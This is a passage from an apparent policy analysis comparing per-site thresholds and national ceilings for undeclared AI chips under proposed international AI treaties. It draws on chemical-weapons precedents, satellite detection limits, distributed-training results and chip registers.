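10^22 FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second) ≈ 7.3 days

10^24 FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second) ≈ 2 years

An undeclared group just within the threshold could reach the approval level in a week, but would need two years of continuous work to reach the forbidden level. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. The authors accept that the coalition might have to lower the threshold to 8, and say they chose 16 partly because lower thresholds would be increasingly infeasible to enforce.

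Better training methods would quickly make the threshold obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Keeping the same protection would mean lowering the threshold from 16 to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than 1 after three. This is one reason they propose banning research into more efficient training as well as large training runs.

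### Higher thresholds elsewhere

Other proposals allow far more. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which Anthony Aguirre revised in 2025, would require reports on models that use more than 10^25 FLOP in total or run at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. It would forbid anything above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP per second. These limits apply to each model rather than to each site, so a datacenter with 50,000 H100s might have nothing to report if a hundred customers each ran a small model on 500 of them.

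Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four specify thresholds. One of the four, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, has the same limits on total FLOP as Aguirre's proposal, but its speed limits are ten times lower.

The fourth is less clear. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute a ban above 10^25 FLOP to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). But Al Ramiah and colleagues give that number, along with 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster, as an example of what regulatory proposals often cite, and they suggest that a panel of experts should keep revising the limits. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the later table may show what the group had in mind, but the 2025 paper proposes 10^25 less firmly than the table implies.

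According to the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a site threshold by imposing reporting duties on single datacenters with very fast internal networks and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 FLOP per second. The US government has since rescinded the order.

The table converts speeds at 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100.

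| Proposal or rule | Report, licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents in one group; 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100-equivalents); 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100-equivalents); 10^27 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100-equivalents); 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100-equivalents); 10^27 FLOP |
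| US executive order of 2023 (rescinded) | 10^20 FLOP per second in one datacenter (100,000 H100-equivalents); 10^26 FLOP | None |

Much of the spread comes from different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI progress at about its 2025 level, so their ban starts slightly below the compute already used to train some openly available models. One of these, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The bans at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed a training run more than 300 times as large.

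### Chips below the threshold, and chips nobody finds

Under the MIRI draft, owners may keep groups of chips totaling fewer than 16 H100-equivalents where they are, undeclared, provided they do not combine them into a larger group, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for forbidden training. Governments must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales so that they can detect new large groups.

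The authors considered registering every loose chip but decided against it. They expected few to be missing from the records once governments had catalogued all the larger groups, and thought whistleblowers would help expose new ones.

The draft relies heavily on that expectation, because it limits the size of each small group but not the national total. Under another clause, governments must not house chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, but the clause doesn't specify a number.

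An appendix to the draft gives a timetable for finding chips that should have been declared but were not: groups above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest, down to 16, by the second year, with single chips marked "Never".

The treaty text is stricter than the timetable in its appendix. It gives each government 120 days to locate every group of more than 16 chips and move it into declared facilities. A government still looking for groups of 50 chips on day 121 would be in breach of the treaty even though it was on the appendix's schedule. Other members would have to decide whether the delay was a violation or ordinary slow progress, and the draft doesn't specify how many missing chips they should overlook.

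It does have a sensible rule for scrap. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, so an owner can't write off a thousand chips as faulty and use them elsewhere. The rule can't establish what happened to chips that owners discarded before the agreement began. Those chips would appear in sales records but not in the inspectors' count, and nobody could prove that they no longer existed.

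The appendix says that monitoring should ensure that "no significant number" of existing chips escapes. What would be significant is left open.

### How many is "not many"?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a system for checking that "not many" advanced AI chips are at undeclared locations, and that not many chips at declared locations lack required safeguards. Baker's hypothetical agreement requires governments to declare every such chip, so "not many" describes a tolerance rather than a site threshold like MIRI's 16 chips.

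Baker doesn't put a number on "many", but warns in a footnote that small tolerances can add up. If a violation took 10,000 chips, and inspectors were willing to miss up to 6,000 at secret sites and another 6,000 with disabled safeguards, a government could have 12,000 without failing either check, so the tolerance for each check has to be smaller than the tolerance for the whole system.

Baker's estimate of inspection costs assumes that a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. For comparison, Google trained its PaLM model on about 6,000 chips over two months. Baker meant the assumption as a rough basis for costing, but it is far above the MIRI figures. Ten thousand H100s would reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold for a ban in a little over a day.

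The estimate also shows how the size of the tolerance affects the inspectors' workload. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the register and check that each one was where its owner said. If N chips are on the register and M of them are missing, the number of checks needed to catch at least one missing chip with probability p is:

checks = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

It is practical to check for thousands of missing AI chips, but not for a handful. A recent estimate puts the world total at 20.2 million chips. If all of them were on a register, inspectors who wanted a 90 per cent chance of detection would need about 4,650 checks to notice that 10,000 were missing and 46,500 to notice that 1,000 were. To notice that 16 were missing, they would need about 2.9 million checks, or one for every seven chips on the register.

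For chips that were never registered, Baker relies on monitoring chip factories and purchases of datacenter equipment, together with satellites, informants and challenge inspections.

Two longer verification reports followed in 2025, one by Baker and colleagues and the other by Ben Harack and colleagues. Both cover on-site inspectors, a registry of chip locations, satellites and whistleblower protection. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, both focus on methods, and neither sets a threshold for how much computing counts as large-scale.

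### Has anyone proposed a national total?

None of the thresholds in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison applies to the total of a country's undeclared chips. Two of the proposals would let authorities limit chip production. Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to give their chipmakers production quotas, and the MIRI draft lets the coalition cap the world's yearly output. These limits slow the growth of the total stock, but they don't set how much of it may go undeclared.

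Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closer. It is a scheme for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. Its target is to track 98.5 per cent of AI chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, puts the target at about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing.

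Those targets would leave 200,000 to 300,000 chips untracked in a stock of 20.2 million. Both accounts give a share of the world's chips rather than an allowance for each country, so the figures do not rule out all of the untracked chips being in one place.

A percentage threshold also allows more chips as the total stock grows. If the world had 40 million chips, 1.5 per cent would be 600,000. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not from their share of the total. That seems right for a secret training run, which needs the same amount of computing however much everyone else has. A percentage makes more sense as a measure of how well inspectors do their job.

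The percentage is also accurate only if the total is correct. Friedman objects that governments would still have to trust each other's first declarations of how much computing they have. Suppose inspectors believe there are 20.2 million chips, track 19.9 million of them, and report 98.5 per cent. If the true total is 21 million, they have tracked less than 95 per cent, and 1.1 million chips are untracked instead of 300,000.

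Plan A leaves out phones and laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. The plan suggests that if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments could either limit it with tradable allowances or have the chips redesigned so that they can't train AI. Limiting production would restrict the total amount of unregistered computing, but it wouldn't limit how much each country may hold.

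### How many chips are there, and who owns them?

The figure of 20.2 million comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten use its estimates to work out how much could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

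An owner is "unknown" in this data if outside researchers couldn't identify it from public information. For example, a university might have bought 200 chips through a reseller and never announced it. The university knows where the chips are, the reseller has an invoice, and the tax office may have a copy. If the government required reporting, owners would probably report most chips with unknown owners within weeks.

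Some chip owners also have reasons not to disclose their chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. But the Chinese government may know about these chips even if American customs officers don't, and if so, it could declare them under an agreement.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house about 15 per cent of the world's chips, or roughly 3 million. At least 12.7 million chips therefore have a known owner but no known building. Epoch AI studied large, visible datacenters, and a full search would locate many more chips. But if an agreement began with only these public records, about 17 million chips would count as unaccounted for, and almost all of them would be doing ordinary work.

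Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million chips. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It is rough partly because a government could hide chips that belong to a well-known company, which the million excludes, and partly because the world total is an estimate. A 5 per cent error in that total would mean another million chips more or fewer.

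Newly made chips are much easier to count. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the step that packages them with memory. Only three firms produce the special memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few dozen plants could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a declared datacenter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if this worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began, because no new ones could reach secret sites.

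### How small a site can outsiders find?

Satellites can find large datacenters mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents use about 10 megawatts of power, nearly all of which turns into heat. A datacenter using that much power needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out.

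An operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents can cool them with air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units of a type found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

The table combines these signs with the times and targets in the MIRI draft.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registration | Visible signs if nobody hides the site |
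|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very large site and power supply |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | Cooling towers or large chillers |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Chillers like a hospital's |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | Ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Not assessed |

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could therefore complete a forbidden training run in 12 days, and from above it might look like any other building with a chiller.

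The only direct test of satellite detection is by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise datacenters in satellite images. It found every datacenter above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. With only four sites, the misses could be chance, since a program that found half of all such sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no datacenters between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the point at which detection fails could be well below 10,000 H100-equivalents.

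Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Even without Clymer's test, the facts about cooling equipment make it plausible that detection gets harder somewhere below that size. Scher and colleagues reached a similar judgement earlier. They consider sites of 10,000 chips relatively easy to find, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

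Electricity records become less useful in the same way. An earlier study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that there are between 335 and 1,325 datacenters above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. It estimates 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for 100 H100-equivalents. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and other businesses that run day and night use similar amounts, and such a site could go unnoticed among the millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States alone.

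A government looking for chips in its own territory has better tools. It can require owners to report, demand sales records from distributors, question the technicians who build datacenters and send police to inspect suspicious warehouses. A threshold of 16 is therefore less impractical than the satellite evidence suggests, as long as the government wants to find the chips. Foreign inspectors would depend on the government they were checking for much of the same information.

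### Sites that someone is hiding

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to conceal the site. Concealment can weaken several visible signs at once. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain.

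Even if satellites miss a secret datacenter, the builders, engineers, suppliers or AI researchers it needs might reveal it. The nuclear record supports relying on such sources. Baker examined the four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency had investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's ordinary procedures were not the main reason for any of these investigations. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence services were the main or only reason. In Iraq, the agency was using exceptional powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War.

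A government's hidden chips would gradually wear out, and under a working agreement it could not replace them. But better training methods could more than make up for the losses. If a government hid 100,000 chips and lost a fifth of the remainder each year, it would have about 51,000 after three years. If training had become three times as efficient each year, those chips could do what 1.4 million could have done at the start. The MIRI draft's ban on research is meant to prevent this, so its chip threshold depends on inspectors being able to detect forbidden research as well as hidden hardware.

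## Where does the comparison between chemicals and chips hold, and where does it fail?

Several authors have recommended the Convention as a model for controlling AI hardware, and Al Ramiah and colleagues make the fullest case. They compare AI chips to precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. In their view, controlling chips can stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it, just as controlling precursors can stop a weapon before anyone makes it. They would apply the Convention's declarations to datacenters, and its challenge inspections to facilities suspected of exceeding a limit on computing.

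*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI chips. It briefly mentions the Convention as a precedent, citing Al Ramiah and colleagues on precursors. It lists four weaknesses in the comparison between chips and nuclear material, but none in the comparison between chips and chemicals. Scher and colleagues cite the Convention as a precedent for making governments declare facilities and open them to inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) includes the OPCW among its case studies and notes that members can suspend the rights of a state that fails to correct a breach.

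These are reasonable precedents for an inspectorate. But neither Ansari nor Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss the one-tonne ceiling or the plant thresholds when they make the comparison, so they leave open whether either kind of number would suit chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues also overrate the inspections when they write that the system makes it difficult to keep a covert programme undetected. In Syria, inspectors knew for years that the declaration was wrong but could not find the bombs.

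Whether the convention's ceilings and thresholds suit chips depends on how people use chips, how long they last, how well they work together when they are in different places, what a given amount of computing can do, and who makes them.

### Civilian use

The one-tonne ceiling does little harm because hardly anyone has a lawful need for sarin. By contrast, the world has about 20 million AI chips, and Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that factories make millions more each year for a wide range of civilian and commercial uses. In this respect chips resemble phosgene or thiodiglycol, for which the Convention sets no national limit. A low cap on all of a country's AI chips would restrict lawful industry, as a cap on plastics production would.

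Civilian use therefore favours the site threshold, which leaves ordinary users alone and asks only large ones to report.

A supporter of the national ceiling can answer that it would apply only to undeclared chips, so a hospital could still buy more computing as long as it declared it. This is a good answer, but declaring would burden small firms, which would have to fill in forms and perhaps admit inspectors. Ansari cites a warning by Puri that lowering computing thresholds far enough to catch small dangerous AI systems would disrupt a great deal of harmless academic and business work.

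Chips are also easier to repurpose than chemicals. An operator can switch a chip from answering customers' questions to training a model by loading different software, and the work leaves no residue like the chemical that inspectors found at Barzah in Syria. An inspector has no trace of past work to examine unless the hardware keeps a secure log.

Software can help inspectors tell what chips are being used for at sites that cooperate. Ansari describes programs that recognised AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has tested them systematically against operators who disguise their work, and they need access to the site's data. At undeclared sites inspectors would know even less about what the chips were for, so an AI agreement would have to rely more on quantities than the Convention does.

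### Chips accumulate

The thresholds for Schedule 2 and 3 plants count what a plant does in a year. That suits substances that industry uses up, but a chip bought this year can do the same work next year. If purchases are steady, the stock settles at roughly:

stock = amount acquired per year × years that each unit lasts

Suppose small buyers in one country acquire 20,000 H100-equivalents a year without declaring them, and each chip works for five years. The undeclared stock will reach 100,000. If factories instead bought 20,000 kg of a chemical each year and used each delivery within a month, they would have only about 1,700 kg on hand.

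A direct copy of the Schedule 2 rule would therefore work badly. A site that installed 15 H100-equivalents every year would never exceed a yearly threshold of 16, but after five years it would have 75. The published proposals for chips avoid this problem by measuring the capacity present at a site, but a threshold for each site does not stop the number of small sites from growing. The Convention limits accumulation through the part of the one-tonne rule that caps a country's stock. Because chips last and can accumulate, this favours a national ceiling for them too.

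Old chips break and fall behind new ones, which slows accumulation, but they probably don't break fast enough to make a limit unnecessary. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. That is about one interruption for every six years of chip time, and not every interruption means a dead chip.

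Older chips can also work alongside newer ones. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google DeepMind combined two generations of Google's chips in single training runs and got models as good as those trained on one type. A national ceiling measured in H100-equivalents would account for the lower speed of older chips.

### Can separate sites act as one?

If ten workshops each make 100 kg of mustard gas, a few lorries can bring the whole tonne together. But 1,000 chips split evenly between ten buildings are equivalent to 1,000 in one building only if they can exchange data quickly enough.

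In the usual method of training across several groups of chips, each group has a copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the groups average their corrections to the model so the copies stay identical. A step can take less than a second inside a datacenter, but Avraham and colleagues estimate that one exchange of corrections over a home internet connection would take tens of minutes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that the plain version of this method would need 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 at internet speeds.

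That delay is the best argument for relying on a site threshold, because it makes scattered chips much less useful for training than the same chips in one place. Since 2023, however, researchers have found ways to avoid most of it. As *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains, a method called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps (for example, 30) and then send only the overall change, instead of exchanging data at every step.

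They can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) made each message 146 times smaller and sent one every 30 steps, cutting traffic by a factor of about 4,400. Their model has 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a test in which the company Macrocosmos split a 100-billion-parameter model among many chips so that none had to hold all of it. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on three supercomputers.

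| Training run | Parameters | Locations | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time, over the internet | 5.5 per cent of the time spent communicating |
| Pluralis-8B (Avraham and colleagues) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer chips | 37 per cent less efficient than H100s in one place |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 chips in five American datacenters | About 35 per cent slower than chips in one place |
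| Google DeepMind | 12 billion | Four American regions | More than 20 times faster than conventional methods over distance |
| Three supercomputers | Small model | Three | 6 per cent of the time spent communicating, and a clearly worse model |

The losses in the last column are not directly comparable, because time spent communicating does not include any harm to the model. In the supercomputer experiment, the model scored 34.7 on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, against 28.2 for the same training in one place. Google DeepMind found almost no such harm in its own tests, where models trained with its method averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmarks and conventionally trained ones 64.4.

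Orion-100B is the weakest evidence in the table, although its model is the largest. Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days because of the cost, when the model had processed only 1.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 35 per cent figure also seems to leave out the pauses in which sites synchronised their copies of the model. Those pauses took 18 per cent of the time, and counting them would reduce the speed to roughly half that of chips in one place.

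Covenant-72B is much stronger evidence, because the developers finished the model. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a datacenter on almost twice as much text. LLaMA-2-70B did better on some other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares Covenant-72B to models people were using in 2023 or 2024.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP for each parameter and token. With 1.1 trillion tokens, Covenant-72B took:

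6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft would ban a new training run. Each participant's basic machine had eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, just above the draft's threshold of 16. The draft would count all the machines as one group because their owners had networked them to work together. But inspectors would first have to discover that machines in different places belonged to the same project.

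The owners could try to hide the connection. Ansari cites Krys and colleagues, who judge that participants could probably disguise their communication because some methods exchange data only about every half hour. Losing a site might not stop the project. In Google DeepMind's method, the remaining sites carry on when one fails, and presumably they would also carry on if police switched one off.

The need for a network still favours the site threshold, but less than it did a few years ago. At up to 20 sites and 72 billion parameters, chips at separate sites came close to adding up as kilograms of a chemical do. As distance reduces performance less, a country's total stock of chips matters more, which strengthens the case for a national ceiling.

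Defenders of the site threshold can reply that nobody has publicly trained a leading model this way. Cruz, who supports distributed training, thinks methods that give every site a full copy of the model bring diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen sites. A secret project with hundreds of sites would also need more staff, more suppliers and more luck. Most of the results in the table come from organisations that promote distributed training, so they may show the technique at its best. These are good reasons to think that 500 small sites are still much less useful for training than one large site, but the gap could keep narrowing.

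The reply doesn't hold for running finished models, because separate copies don't have to exchange data. If one copy needs eight H100s, 500 buildings with 64 H100s each can run 4,000 copies, as many as a single datacenter with 32,000 H100s. NVIDIA (2026) explains how to run what it calls frontier-class models on eight linked DGX Spark desktop computers.

Some stages of training are similar. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that much of the computing in a very large future project will go into producing artificial training data and into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Both are easier to divide among sites than the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

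Anyone with the files of a finished model can also copy it, which nobody can do with a tonne of sarin. A government that trained or stole one dangerous model could run copies at all its small sites. The site threshold offers little protection against this, so the relevant number is the national total.

### A chip that grows more capable

A given amount of computing becomes more dangerous as training methods improve, whereas a kilogram of sarin is as poisonous now as it was when negotiators finished the Convention in 1992.

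The computing needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability falls over time, but estimates of how fast vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts the improvement at two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability and finds that the training computing needed for a fixed ability falls about sixfold a year. For the most efficient models, its central estimate is ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several other estimates, including one that the computing needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months for language models from 2012 to 2023.

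The table shows what each rate would do to an undeclared stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody added a single chip.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | After three years, equal to today's |
|---|---|---|
| Gains that help runs of every size, 2012 to 2023 | 1.1 times | 13,000 |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 195,000 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6 times | 2.2 million |
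| The same, for the most efficient models | 9 times | 7.3 million |

About three to six times a year seems a sensible rate to plan for, although the true rate could be well outside that range.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency depended on scale, so large training runs benefited far more than small ones. The biggest single gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, on which today's language models are based. Improvements that helped equally at every size together raised efficiency by a factor of only 2.6 over the whole period. If that pattern continues, a dozen hidden chips will become more dangerous much more slowly than a large datacenter.

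But small sites can also use models that others have trained. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on two ways to do this. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing. Distillation trains a smaller model on the answers of a large one. One per cent of 10^24 FLOP is 10^22, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week on the MIRI draft's assumptions. A small site's capabilities therefore depend on which models its owner can obtain as well as on how efficiently it could train one from scratch.

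Rising efficiency weakens any fixed limit, so it favours neither national ceilings nor site thresholds. A site threshold of 16 chips soon can't be lowered any further. A national ceiling of 100,000 could be lowered to about 460 after three years of sixfold annual progress, but that would be far too low for inspectors to verify.

Governments could revise the numbers regularly. The expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less computing than any earlier model needed. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change its computing threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. An AI agreement would need an equally quick procedure. The Convention's members took until 2009, 12 years after the treaty entered into force, to agree on a rule for weak mixtures of the most dangerous Schedule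 2 chemicals.

Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues want to raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A higher threshold makes sense for a rule meant to single out the leading models, since the computing used to train them has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An agreement meant to prevent a fixed level of danger would have to lower its thresholds instead.

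### Few factories and serial numbers

Chips are much easier to count than chemicals. More than 5,000 industrial sites have made declarations under the Convention, while Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories able to make reasonably advanced processors in 2023. Manufacturers can also give every chip its own number. They can't do this with a kilogram of thiodiglycol, which looks like any other kilogram and is used up when a factory makes ink from it.

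Al Ramiah and colleagues propose registering each chip at the factory, with an identifier built into the hardware or its software, and recording every later owner and transfer. Auditors would compare the register with factory logs, customs papers and purchase records. A country's undeclared total would then be:

undeclared chips = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips certified as destroyed − chips declared

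The OPCW can do a similar subtraction for Schedule 2 chemicals, but the result depends on figures from the government concerned. Most countries make no advanced AI chips, so almost all of their supply would also appear in another country's records. Serial numbers would also make mismatches easier to resolve. If two governments' figures differed by 50 chips, a register of serial numbers could identify those chips and their last recorded owners, which a record of tonnages cannot do.

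Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add two checks that need no tracking equipment in the chips. Inspectors could visit chip factories to confirm how many chips they produce, and governments could search customs data for imports far above what a country's declared datacenters need. Wasil and colleagues note that a government could evade the customs check by making its own chips or using older ones.

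The concentration of supply clearly helps with a national ceiling, but less with a site threshold, because a serial number proves that a chip exists but not where it is or what else is in the room. Ansari rates location checks based on signal timing as feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that they would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. However, an owner could still conceal a chip by disconnecting it.

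The main objection is that this advantage may come too late and may not last. A register of new chips would not account for the millions already in use, and it would lose much of its value if more countries learned to make advanced chips. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing could become dispersed enough to undermine hardware controls by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one. A register needs less new technology than most of the controls Ansari assesses, so governments could start one soon. Waiting would increase the number of chips with no official record.

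Consumer chips are a harder problem. Most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B used them, and by the same rule of thumb the training run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, above the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, and a register limited to datacenter chips would also miss them. Including them would make the national total more complete, but officials would have to track far more devices, many of them in people's homes.

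## How could a national ceiling and a site threshold work together for undeclared chips?

A site threshold leaves small groups of chips undeclared, and a national ceiling could limit what those groups add up to. No published proposal combines the two, so the design below is only an illustration, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. It has three rules:

- Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents at one site, or in one linked group, must declare them to international inspectors.
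- All the smaller holdings in a country may not exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents in total at any time.
- Owners of smaller holdings report them to their own government, which sends the inspectors national totals without names or addresses.

The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents comes from Scher and colleagues. With that threshold alone, a country could keep 10,000 undeclared H100-equivalents at 625 sites of 16 each, and nothing would stop it from having ten times as many sites. If a national ceiling of 10,000 also applied, the 626th full site would put the country in breach. The owner of that site would have done nothing wrong, so the government has to be responsible for staying within the ceiling, as it is for the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals.

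The table shows three possible ceilings. The shares are of the world's 20.2 million chips, counted as one H100-equivalent each.

| Ceiling (H100-equivalents) | Full sites of 16 | Share of world stock | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP if pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62 | 0.005 per cent | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 625 | 0.05 per cent | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 0.5 per cent | 7 hours |

A single site with 16 chips would need about five years. These times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is 40 per cent of an H100's 16-bit peak, and that pooling chips does not slow them. Chips in separate buildings would be slower, perhaps by half. If the chips used 8-bit numbers, as the MIRI draft assumes, all the times would fall by 60 per cent.

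Owners would also need an official list for converting their chips to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this conversion by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s by this measure, so an owner could keep six of them undeclared (13.8 H100-equivalents) but would have to declare seven (16.1). Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy, because real performance can differ from the specification.

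The difference could matter most for running finished models, which small sites can each do on their own. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If small owners bought similar hardware, a fixed ceiling in H100-equivalents would allow almost 1.8 times as much of this work after one year.

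### How low would the ceiling have to be?

A government that wanted to misuse its small owners' chips would not have to link 625 rooms over the internet. It could collect 1,250 ordinary eight-chip servers and put them in one building. That would break the site threshold at once, but inspectors would need time to notice. The ceiling is low enough if the collected chips cannot finish a forbidden training run before then:

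ceiling = forbidden FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds until detection)

Suppose inspectors need 60 days. The answer then depends almost entirely on where the agreement bans training.

| Training ban above | Ceiling that leaves 60 days for detection | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 480 | 0.002 per cent |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4,800 | 0.02 per cent |
| 10^26 FLOP | 48,000 | 0.2 per cent |
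| 10^27 FLOP | 480,000 | 2.4 per cent |

A ceiling of 10,000 would therefore suit a ban at about 2 × 10^25. It would be about 20 times too high for the ban at 10^24 in the MIRI draft, and much lower than necessary for the bans at 10^27 in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

Equal ceilings also add up across countries. If 193 states could each keep 10,000 H100-equivalents undeclared, the total would be 1.93 million, or almost 10 per cent of the world stock. Most countries have far fewer than 10,000, but ten allied governments could pool 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents.

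Governments could instead set each ceiling as a share of the country's own chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If the ceiling were 0.05 per cent, the United States could leave about 7,300 H100-equivalents undeclared and China about 1,000. China would be unlikely to accept that, and a secret training run needs the same number of chips in either country. An equal ceiling for every country is easier to defend, but it should be low enough that the combined undeclared chips of several allies would not be dangerous.

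### An allowance, a margin or a trigger?

"No more than 10,000 undeclared chips" could mean three different things, and officials would check each of them differently.

The national ceiling could be an allowance, as in the design above. Small owners could together lawfully keep up to 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the country could use the full amount. Officials would check compliance by adding up the owners' reports, comparing the sum with what dealers sold to small customers, and visiting a sample of addresses.

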